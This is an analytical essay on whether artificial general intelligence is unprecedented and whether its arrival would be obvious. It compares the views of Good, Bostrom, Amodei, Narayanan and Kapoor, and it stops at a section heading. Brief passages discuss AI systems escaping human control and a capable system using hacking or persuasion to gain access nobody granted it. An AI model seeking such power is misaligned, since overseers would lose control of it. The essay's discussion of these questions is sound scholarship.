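# Whether artificial general intelligence can be judged by analogy to past technologies, and whether its arrival would be obvious

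## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, which causes much of the disagreement about AGI. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build such a system, investors have given them very large sums, and officials try to plan for when one of them succeeds.

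People planning for AGI assume that somebody will be able to tell when it arrives. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its new model Astra. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser asked AI researchers about this. One thought that AGI had come years earlier, and others thought that current systems still fell short.

### Two claims, four positions

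People who are confident that we would recognize AGI when it arrived often hold two beliefs. The uniqueness claim is that AGI differs so much from past technologies that they are no guide to it. The obviousness claim is that competent observers would agree, at or near the time AGI arrived, that it had arrived. In *agi (disambiguation)*, Sun (2025) describes hearing both in conversations around San Francisco. A friend dismissed the problem of defining AGI by saying "We'll know AGI when we see it." An AI engineer told Sun that the question had no answer: "It's like asking when aliens will land on earth." The engineer's comparison combines the two beliefs, since an alien landing would have no precedent and nobody expects to need a definition to notice one. Sun was unconvinced because people still argue about UFOs.

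Neither claim entails the other. People mostly recognise things by their likeness to earlier examples, so a technology without any might be unusually hard to recognise, and observers could argue for years over what would count. A thing can also be unmistakable without being new; the second atomic explosion, for example, was no harder to identify than the first.

Some writers agree that AGI would be unprecedented but doubt that its arrival would be obvious. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, call AGI unprecedented and historical analogies of limited value. But they also say AGI is "not a single, well-defined threshold", and they are unsure whether controlled tests could establish that a system had the relevant abilities. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for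 Artificial General Intelligence*, comes close to the same position. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has watched a thousand Earths develop AI, so nobody has the statistics needed to treat any particular achievement as a reliable sign that AGI was near. Yudkowsky's main subject is whether people would know that AGI was near, which differs somewhat from whether they would know that it had arrived.

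The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, deny both claims. They expect AI to follow the course of electricity, computing and the internet, and they hold that people could judge a system to be AGI only after its consequences had played out. This is a version of the hindsight claim, which holds that people could identify and date the arrival of AGI only some time afterwards. The hindsight claim goes further than denying that the arrival would be obvious, because someone could think that most people would miss AGI at first without thinking that a later historian could date it.

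The remaining position, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe in order to reject, compares AGI to nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or does not, and reaching that goal had immediate consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people expect the same of AGI, and those who talk of a "Manhattan Project for AGI" assume the resemblance.

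| Are past technologies a guide to AGI? | Would observers recognise it on arrival? | Holder or example |
|---|---|---|
| No, it is unique | Yes, it would be obvious | The engineer who spoke to Sun about aliens |
| No, it is unique | No, it would be easy to miss | Sarma and colleagues; in large part Yudkowsky |
| Yes, it is an ordinary technology | No, people could date it only later | Narayanan and Kapoor |
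| Yes, it is comparable to nuclear weapons | Yes, it would be obvious | Talk of a "Manhattan Project for AGI" |

The comparison with nuclear weapons argues by analogy that AGI's arrival would be obvious. Nobody could doubt that the bomb existed, and AGI resembles the bomb, so nobody could doubt that AGI existed either. Anyone who argues this way gives up the uniqueness claim, at least about recognition, because the argument relies on a past technology. The engineer who spoke of aliens therefore needs a different argument, presumably one based on what an AGI could do.

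Narayanan and Kapoor also reason from history, and differ from people who invoke the bomb mainly over which history to use. Forecasters call this method the outside view: they estimate how a case will turn out from how similar cases turned out, rather than from the workings of the case itself (the inside view). The set of similar cases is the reference class. A sudden, public arrival looks likely if AGI is classed with nuclear weapons, but much less likely if it is classed with electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts many further inventions. Such technologies have most of their effect through diffusion, the spread of a technology into use together with the changes in jobs and organisation that this requires. In American manufacturing, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity rose across whole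 sectors two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They also caution that software spreads faster than wiring, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. If the uniqueness claim is right, no reference class fits and the outside view is of little use.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on the arms races that new technologies might set off, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the brain, can acquire general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and are usable wherever industry or the armed forces would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble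 a brain, as long as it could replace one in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

Gubrud's paper already contains a form of the uniqueness claim. Gubrud noted that predictions of technological unemployment and robot soldiers were old, but had always lacked "a general replacement for the human brain". The paper also gives a reason to doubt that AGI would arrive at a clear moment. Gubrud thought that real AI systems would probably be only roughly humanlike, and that they would develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. In that case, an observer waiting for a system equivalent to a human might never see one.

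The term spread from a different source. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), Peter Voss shares the credit with Goertzel and Legg. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book appeared in 2005, and a series of conferences under the same name helped establish the term among researchers.

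Goertzel had reservations about the name "AGI" from early on, and two of them bear on whether anyone could recognize it. The first is that no real system will ever be totally general, so generality comes in degrees. The second is that "intelligence" has no settled meaning. Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel still found no broadly accepted precise definition of AGI, only several closely related meanings. Speaking to Musser in 2026, he called the human level "an arbitrary point". If he is right, there is no natural threshold for AGI, and people have to choose one.

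People have drawn the line for AGI in different places over time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term mean superintelligence or consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were general, though barely articulate, so by that standard AGI arrived with them.

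### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort the many published definitions into three groups, by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour on tests.

Their example of a definition by effects is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether AI outperforms people at most work depends on what employers, regulators and customers allow it to do, so on this reading the definition describes the state of the world more than a machine. That reading can be disputed, because Sarma and colleagues adopt a very similar definition but write of systems *capable* of performing most such work, and they treat it as a measure of ability that requires no economic transformation. Adding the word "capable" turns a definition by effects into one by ability,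 and could change the date of AGI by years. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes purer examples of definitions by effects, such as growth of 10% in the world economy, a yardstick that comes from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

Goertzel's early definition, which Sun quotes, emphasizes a system's inner workings. It requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. Anyone using this definition would have to find out how a system works as well as what it can do.

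As an example of behaviour on tests, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on how well a system answers exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Anyone with access to the system can check the result within days, but success in exams may not amount to general intelligence.

Whether AGI's arrival would be obvious depends on how AGI is defined, so anyone who claims it will be obvious needs to say which definition they mean. If the test is passing an exam, the result could be obvious within a week. If it is a change in world economic growth, economists would take years to confirm it. If it is self-understanding, it might never be obvious to anyone outside the system.

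Survey forecasts can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky describes a survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 44 years. A random subset was instead asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their corresponding figure was 121 years, though the two conditions sound nearly equivalent. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which the corresponding medians were still 69 years apart, at 2047 and 2116.

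### Reaching a threshold, recognising it and feeling its effects

In this debate, a threshold is a level of ability at which something is supposed to change. Sometimes only the label changes, and a system above the threshold counts as AGI. Sometimes the consequences are supposed to change in kind, so that a small further gain in ability brings a large change in the world. Toner (2026) observes that people often use "AGI" in this second way, to predict a phase change, and recommends that they name the specific milestone they mean, such as the full automation of AI research, and explain why it would bring the change about. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AGI is a threshold of this second kind, so they expect nothing in particular to happen on the day a system qualifies as AGI.

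Even where a threshold is real, three events can happen at different times: a system reaches the capability, people recognise that it has, and the capability has large-scale effects. At the first atomic test, in July 1945, the people watching knew within a second that the bomb worked, and the effects on the war followed in less than a month. The bomb seems obvious largely because these events were so close together. Sarma and colleagues expect wider gaps for AGI. They distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets or national security. So a researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

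Recognition can come at different points in that sequence. On the obviousness claim, it comes soon after the capability, whether or not any large effects have followed. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, it must come after the effects, because only those effects can show whether the system was transformative.

### Obvious to whom, and how soon

The builders of a system see its results first. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, but most of the world, as Yudkowsky notes, learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima in 1945. So even the standard example of an obvious technology was obvious to some people almost three years before it was obvious to everyone. A company with an AGI might likewise keep it internal for legal or strategic reasons. An announcement would not settle whether AGI had arrived, because a builder might make it too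 early or too late. Narayanan and Kapoor stress how much a company could gain by declaring AGI, and Sun adds that the declaration would also invite scrutiny and backlash.

The US government had inside knowledge of the atomic bomb's development in the 1940s because it was funding the work. Private companies are building today's leading AI systems, so officials depend more on what those companies choose to disclose. One of the most important signs to track is how far AI has automated AI research. Sarma and colleagues judge that outsiders who had to rely on indirect signals would measure this far less reliably than the companies could through their own monitoring.

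Outside experts can at least examine what a company releases, but so far they have not agreed on whether or when AGI arrived. Agüera y Arcas dates it to the early language models. In 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought he had seen it in OpenAI's o3. *AGI is Here* (2026) dates it to the models of that February, using the criteria its writer would have given in 2018. Joscha Bach, a researcher who spoke to Musser, does not think current systems qualify, because they need vast amounts of text and computing power to do what a truly intelligent system would do with much less. The public has less information than any of them, and may judge mainly by what changes at work or in the news.

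It is also unclear how much delay the obviousness claim allows. In a 2024 interview reported in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and expected people to disagree about the month or even the year it arrived. The obviousness claim is compatible with disagreement about the month, and perhaps about the year. But current answers range from several years ago to not yet, which is much too wide a range for the claim to hold if any of the systems in question is AGI. A defender of the claim can answer that none of them is, and that the disagreement will end when AGI does arrive.

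## The case that AGI would be unprecedented and obvious

The argument that AGI would be unlike any earlier invention is older than the term. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. Good had made much the same prediction in a 1959 passage, included in Stafforini's collection of quotations, in which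 he expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

Good's machine is far beyond AGI as most people define it, but he thought AGI would soon lead to it. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. If so, AGI would be a brief stage before something much harder to overlook.

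The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can model the world in their heads. Vinge expected a comparable gap between superhuman machines and people. He called this change a singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He thought it might surprise even the researchers who caused it. That counts against advance warning, but the change could still be obvious once it had happened. He also wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks and from closer links between people and computers, and that most developers of such tools did not recognise what they were working on, which is harder to reconcile with the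 claim that AGI's arrival would be obvious.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would not be "just another technology" and warned against predicting its arrival from the history of other breakthroughs. He thought AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered several speeds for this transition. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises them as a slow takeoff over decades or centuries, a moderate one over months or years, and a fast one over minutes to days.

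Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, finds the term AGI imprecise. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he instead describes "powerful AI", which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do at a computer, and could work unsupervised on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

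Some recent defenders of the uniqueness claim are responding to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens (2026) argues that electricity is the wrong reference class for AI, because every earlier technology complemented human thought, while AI emulates it. On this view, people underestimate AI because they judge possible changes by the largest ones they have already seen.

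All these writers argue that AGI, or what follows it, would be unprecedented, but none argues separately that people would agree it had arrived.

### Five proposed differences

Earlier tools made inventors more productive, but a person still had to do the inventing. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a question from the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) points out that every invention and theory so far had passed through a human mind. He thinks human brainpower is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops, and an AGI that could invent would remove that limit. Earlier technologies did replace people at particular kinds of thinking. Writing took over part of the work of memory, and electronic computers replaced clerks who did arithmetic for a living. But before AI, no technology had replaced the person who decides which problem to work on and whether the answer is any good.

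Good's argument is about replacement, and chess illustrates how gradual that can be. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and everyone who followed chess knew the date. Kasparov then promoted teams of a human and a computer, and argued until at least 2017 that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to oliviahelens, the human partner had stopped being useful sometime around 2013, so the replacement of the human player has only an approximate date.

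The second difference is that people could copy an AGI as soon as they had one. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom contrasts this with human reproduction, which is slow and produces children who remember nothing their parents learned. A billion copies of a program could pool their memories every hour, so each would know what the others had just learned. Printing also makes knowledge easy to copy, but every reader has to learn it afresh. A farmer can breed from a good sheepdog but must train each puppy. Ordinary software is already easy to copy, but copying a skilled worker this way would be new. The available hardware would still limit the number of copies.

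The third difference is breadth. Electricity is useful in almost every industry, but it cannot do any of the work by itself. Computers come closer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) accepts that they are general in a sense, but says they cannot do most human mental work on their own. He thinks breadth matters because it limits where displaced workers can go. When machines took over farming, farm workers moved to factories, where the work was fairly similar. An AI that could do entry-level work in finance, consulting and law would take over similar jobs at the same time, and would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared.

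Domesticated animals complicate the claim that this kind of generality is new. The technology analyst Evans (2024), in *Ways to think about AGI*, remarks that a dog has general intelligence and a superhuman sense of smell. People have therefore put a general, non-human intelligence to work for thousands of years, though one far below their own.

The fourth difference is that an AGI would act on its own initiative, but dogs do this too. Corporations do so on a larger scale, since they own property, sign contracts and pursue aims that few of their staff would choose. Bostrom denies that a corporation is a superintelligence, because its parts are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect and it does many things worse than a single person. A corporation also acts through people, who can refuse or resign. Vinge thought that a superhuman machine would be no more a tool of humanity than people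 are tools of rabbits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control, so that an AGI would act alone only as far as they let it. Observers might then disagree about whether a system was unable to work independently or merely lacked permission.

The last difference, the ability to improve its successors, also has precedents. Toolmakers use lathes to make parts for more precise lathes, and engineers design new chips on computers that use older ones. In both cases people do part of the work, which limits the speed of the cycle. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to do all of it. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for such an explosion too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies. The commenter expected developers to use up the easy sources of improvement, such as extra hardware and the text on the internet, before any system reached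 the human level.

Amodei has become more confident about self-improvement. In 2024 he thought it would probably happen but would matter less than people imagined, because slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit what extra intelligence could achieve. By January 2026 he was reporting that AI wrote much of the code at Anthropic, and he thought one generation of AI might be building the next autonomously within one or two years. He also described the process as already under way and accelerating, so even on his account self-improvement may not begin on any particular day.

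Each of these properties has a partial precedent, but no earlier technology had all of them, and none had them at the level of a skilled person. This is the most convincing form of the uniqueness claim. The closest precedent for the combination is the one Vinge chose, the appearance of human beings, who can do everything on the list except copy themselves quickly. That precedent gives little support to the obviousness claim, because archaeologists still disagree by tens of thousands of years about when people began to think and behave as they do now, though there are no written records from that time.

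### From difference to obviousness

Someone who infers from these differences that AGI would be obvious needs an argument something like this:

1. AGI would have all five properties at once, which no earlier technology has had.
2. A system with those properties would produce clear evidence of them, through its answers to questions, through the lack of any easy task it failed, or through its effects on the world.
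3. Competent observers would see this evidence at or near the time AGI arrived.
4. They would agree on what the evidence meant.
5. So competent observers would agree, at or near the time, that AGI had arrived.

The uniqueness claim supports only the first premise. A thing can differ greatly from everything before it without looking different, even to experts. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. The lack of earlier examples also weakens the fourth premise.

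The second premise mentions three kinds of evidence, and each gives a different route to the conclusion.

Anyone can question an AI system without a laboratory. Because people can ask about anything, their questions should eventually expose a system that lacks general ability. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to use ordinary language very well, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them.

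Good also saw that a test could mislead. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap that somebody had stored in it, which he called a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which would give 1,440 essentially different starting positions and make memorised openings useless. Similarly, a careful questioner would use problems that the system could not have met before. But Good noted that much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master, so a machine working by routine might seem imaginative to observers and even to its own programmer. Questions at the limits of human knowledge are also difficult to use as tests, since few people can tell whether the answers are right.

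François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, proposed a stricter test in 2024. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this test, people look for failures instead of judging whether a system seems intelligent, and one clear failure is enough to show that AGI has not arrived.

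It is much harder to show that a system has reached AGI than to show that it has not. Suppose testers devise 300 new tasks and the system fails none of them. If those tasks are a random sample of some larger set, the testers can be 95% confident only that the system would fail fewer than about one in a hundred tasks in that set. They learn nothing about kinds of task that nobody thought to try. Confidence would grow as more people looked for tasks the system fails and found none, so testers using this criterion would confirm AGI some time after it arrived.

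The criterion may also be too strict. A blind person cannot do a visual puzzle that most people find easy, but nobody concludes that blind people lack general intelligence. A system might likewise have one odd weakness and still do nearly all intellectual work.

Jaggedness complicates both of these routes. A jagged system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. It can impress a questioner yet fail Chollet's criterion, so two competent observers could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Amodei thinks this may not matter, because AI is improving fairly evenly in every direction and developers soon fix the weaknesses that users find. For example, early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed the fault was inherent. He may be right that the gaps will close, but if they close one at a time over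 several years, observers who care about different gaps will give different dates for AGI.

**Effects too large to miss.** If AGI changed the world enough, people could notice its effects without the tests or a definition of AGI. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, although he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. Amodei thinks powerful AI might make the economy grow by 10 to 20% a year.

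This is the best of the three routes if the effects come quickly. If a system went from human level to superintelligence in a few days, observers who had missed the first stage would soon notice the second, and could date the arrival of AGI to within a week or so. Its arrival would then be obvious, however people had interpreted the tests. If the transition took decades, the effects of superintelligence would not help people recognise the AGI that came before it.

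Not all defenders of the uniqueness claim expect quick effects. Amodei rejects the idea that the world would change within days, since even a country of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow and governments to act. He thinks medicine might double the human lifespan within five to ten years of powerful AI, but that nobody might know it yet, because people would still have to live that long. oliviahelens argues that AI can transform the world slowly and still differ in kind from earlier technologies, since slow adoption is better evidence about institutions than about AI. This is a reasonable defence of the uniqueness claim, but it is inconsistent with expecting rapid effects to make AGI's arrival obvious.

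Amodei's comparison of powerful AI with a country does not avoid this problem, because it is about how seriously to take powerful AI after recognising it, and gives no reason to think that recognition would be easy. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should think. The adviser would plainly be alarmed, but already knows that the country exists. The country also appears all at once, whereas Amodei describes the actual progress of AI as smooth.

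### The "not yet general" reply

Defenders of the obviousness claim can answer that today's disagreement will end when AGI arrives. They can likewise say that a jagged system is not yet general, so disagreement about it is to be expected.

This reply has considerable merit because generality is already part of the definition of AGI, not a requirement added merely to save the claim. Bostrom used the same reasoning in 2003 to argue that Deep Blue was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess, and few people now think his standard was too strict.

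But people have often raised the bar after a machine reached it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in an essay on the ethics of AI, report a suggestion that an ability stops counting as intelligence as soon as researchers work out how to give it to a machine. Chess was the standard example before 1997. oliviahelens describes how, after Deep Blue won, critics decided that chess was only a matter of brute force and that real intelligence would require Go, or language. They were probably both changing the standard to exclude machines and learning that chess was a worse test than people had supposed. Evans expects that the same could happen to AGI, with people dismissing some future model as "just software".

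oliviahelens directs this complaint at people who deny that AI is intelligent. It applies equally to those who say that AGI will be obvious. To refute them, a critic would have to point to a system that was AGI and about which competent observers disagreed. Suppose that such a system exists. A defender who treats disagreement as proof that a system is not yet general will reply that this one cannot be AGI, because observers disagree about it, and will be able to say the same of every later system. The obviousness claim has then become unfalsifiable, because "AGI" now means a system that everybody recognises as AGI. Evans warns against defining AGI into existence, as the medieval philosopher Anselm tried to prove that God exists by including existence in the definition of God. The defender here has included recognition in the definition of AGI.

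The reply is legitimate only when a defender can name the ability that a system lacks, and named it as a requirement before anyone tested the system. Continued disagreement does not by itself show that something is missing.

To make the obviousness claim falsifiable, its defenders would therefore need to specify in advance what a system must do to count as AGI and who would judge whether it had arrived. They might adapt Amodei's description and require a system to do a week's unsupervised work as well as a good professional in nine out of ten listed occupations. The judges could be a panel of, say, fifty specialists, including some known sceptics, with full access to each leading system but not to its results on the listed occupations. The defenders would then predict that, within six months of a system first meeting the requirements, at least 90% of the panel would judge that AGI had arrived.

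The panel must not see the results, because the claim is that people would know AGI when they saw it, and members who saw the results might infer the answer from them. The prediction would fail if a system met the requirements and the panel was still divided after six months, even if the panel agreed several years later, as the hindsight claim would lead one to expect. It would also count against the claim if the panel agreed that a system was AGI when it did not meet the requirements, because this would show that something could look like AGI without being it. The defenders could use other numbers, as long as they chose them before the test.

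Defenders could make their prediction safer by setting the requirements at the level of Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone at everything. A panel would be much more likely to agree about such a machine. But the prediction would then be about superintelligence, and would leave open whether anyone would recognise the first AGI, which could come decades earlier in Bostrom's slow scenario.

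## The case that AGI will be recognised only in hindsight

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In May they applied this view to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released o3, and some commentators were calling it AGI. Sceptics usually reply to such claims that nobody agrees on a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this true but beside the point, because something as momentous as AGI should be obvious without one.

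### From effects to hindsight

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, such as mass automation or much faster science.
2. A definition that anyone can apply when a system appears has to refer to properties of the system, since the effects have not happened yet.
3. Those properties do not settle the effects, which also depend on what people later build, permit and reorganise.
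4. So when a company releases a system, nobody can yet know whether it is AGI in the sense that people care about. They can find out only afterwards.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a system's properties do not settle its effects. Narayanan explained why in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Using software engineering as his example, he divides the process by which models come to have effects into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products such as coding agents, and early users learn by trial and error how to work with those products. Finally, organisations change to take advantage of them. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software. He speculates that businesses might eventually stop buying software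 and make their own, but examining a model would not show whether they will.

Narayanan's keynote also gives a reason that concerns the systems themselves. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. A business could give the consistent agent the tasks it handles well, but would find the erratic one nearly useless. The benchmarks his team looked at would give both agents the same score. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen steeply but reliability by only five or ten percentage points. So a high score can be a poor guide to usefulness. But this supports the hindsight claim less than it may seem to, because testers can also measure reliability before anyone deploys the system.

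The argument also has a gap. If AGI means having certain properties, a system either has them on the day of its release or does not, whatever happens later. The conclusion follows only if "AGI" also means having the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor have instead identified a dilemma. People can apply a definition based on properties early, but it leaves the consequences open. If they define AGI by its effects, they have to wait until those effects have occurred. This should worry anyone who hopes to learn from the arrival of AGI what is about to happen, but it does not show that nobody could know what a system was able to do.

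In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that the core of their thesis is its causal account of how AI affects society, which they call "a very weak claim". That account could be true even if everyone agreed on the day AGI arrived and the world then took thirty years to adopt it. oliviahelens similarly complains that they move too quickly from the premise that AI's impacts arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies.

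### The contrast with the atomic bomb

In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They think AGI will have no unmistakable test like the bomb's, because no level of ability has special significance. They also think it will not have immediate consequences like the bomb's. They therefore reject the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI, whose managers could not tell when they had succeeded or how much more to spend. On the podcast Capitalisn't, Narayanan called talk of such a project "deeply misguided".

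They added another difference in May 2026 in their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading systems within months. This is mainly a point about controlling AI, but it also affects whether people would recognise AGI. If several developers reached a similar level within a few months of each other, none of their systems would stand out as the bomb did in 1945.

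The contrast with the bomb is less helpful to the rest of their argument. The scientists who watched the first test in July 1945 could not know how the bomb would affect the war or the decades after it, because that depended on decisions politicians had not yet made. They still knew they had built a bomb, because their definition required only an explosion, which was easy to observe. To show that people will recognise AGI only in hindsight, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need to show that AGI has no comparable test, and not just that its later effects are uncertain.

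### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability, which is the ability to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, which is the ability to change the environment. Unlike capability, power depends on what people allow the system to do. In the AI Snake Oil essay, they point out that Amodei's description of powerful AI mixes the two. It includes abilities such as proving unsolved theorems, but also activities that require access and authority, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

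Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model, confining one to a chat window and giving the other a bank account and a staff of fifty. The copies are equally capable, but the second has far more power. If AGI means capability, either both copies are AGI or neither is, but if it means power, a manager could change whether a copy counts as AGI by changing what it has access to.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the distinction matters mostly for safety. They argue that people can keep even a very capable system under supervision, and that businesses will have strong reasons to do so, which regulation can reinforce. But some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system good enough at hacking or persuasion might gain access that nobody meant to give it. They say *AI as Normal Technology* answers such objections, including those about superhuman persuasion and power-seeking systems.

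Kapoor and Narayanan accept that some effects of AI could come quickly. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is more dangerous than a normal technology, writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In their reply to him in AI as Normal Technology, they note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adapt. People might therefore notice a new capability for attack within days, even if the same system took decades to raise productivity. But a dangerous system need not be general, so noticing one would not necessarily mean recognising AGI.

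### Objections to the three kinds of definition

The AI Snake Oil essay objects separately to defining AGI by its effects, by its inner workings and by its behaviour on tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think each kind of definition has a fatal flaw, but their objections vary in strength.

They object to defining AGI by its effects, and argue that it is a category error to test in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. If society never lets AI systems run large experiments on human subjects, no AI system can do the whole job of a medical researcher, however capable it is. They also make the stronger claim that people will not know whether AI could do most work until it is in use everywhere, because no simulation is as messy as a real workplace. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent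 can learn from real failures only after they happen, and people may not want it tested on them.

The claim about real workplaces is the best argument that AGI will be recognised only in hindsight, because it concerns what a system can do and not only the effects that follow. But finding out what a system can do would require less widespread use than the claim implies. Researchers test a new drug on a sample of patients, not the whole population. Evaluators could likewise try a system in 300 jobs, chosen at random from across the economy, and compare it with human workers for six months. The trial would miss rare failures, and some employers would refuse to take part, but it could answer most of the question within a year, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades.

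Narayanan and Kapoor say less about definitions based on inner workings. Researchers cannot easily observe whether a system understands causes or plans as people do, so they use behaviour as a proxy, most famously in the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers then find ways to build systems that pass such tests without the inner workings the tests were meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect systems with uneven abilities to transform the economy long before any system is humanlike in every respect. This is a good reason to ignore such definitions for someone interested in effects, but not for someone who wants to know whether a machine can think.

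They object to behavioural definitions because developers learn to beat the benchmarks without making systems more useful. They imagine a better version of o3 that could use any tool on the internet. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program and copy its moves, although language models themselves play moderately well at best. A person who used a chess program in a tournament would be cheating, but an office worker who used a calculator would not, so observers could reasonably disagree about whether the skill belongs to the system.

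Narayanan's research suggests a way around some of these problems. According to his keynote, his team gives AI agents a budget of a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have addressed in an unreleased paper. The agents cannot look up the answer, and the researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, can judge the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the first agents' papers. The three plan to repeat such tests with newer models, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. If a behavioural test can warn people that AI is close to automating AI research, a similar but broader test could presumably show that a system had reached a stated level of general ability.

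### Smooth growth and the AI effect

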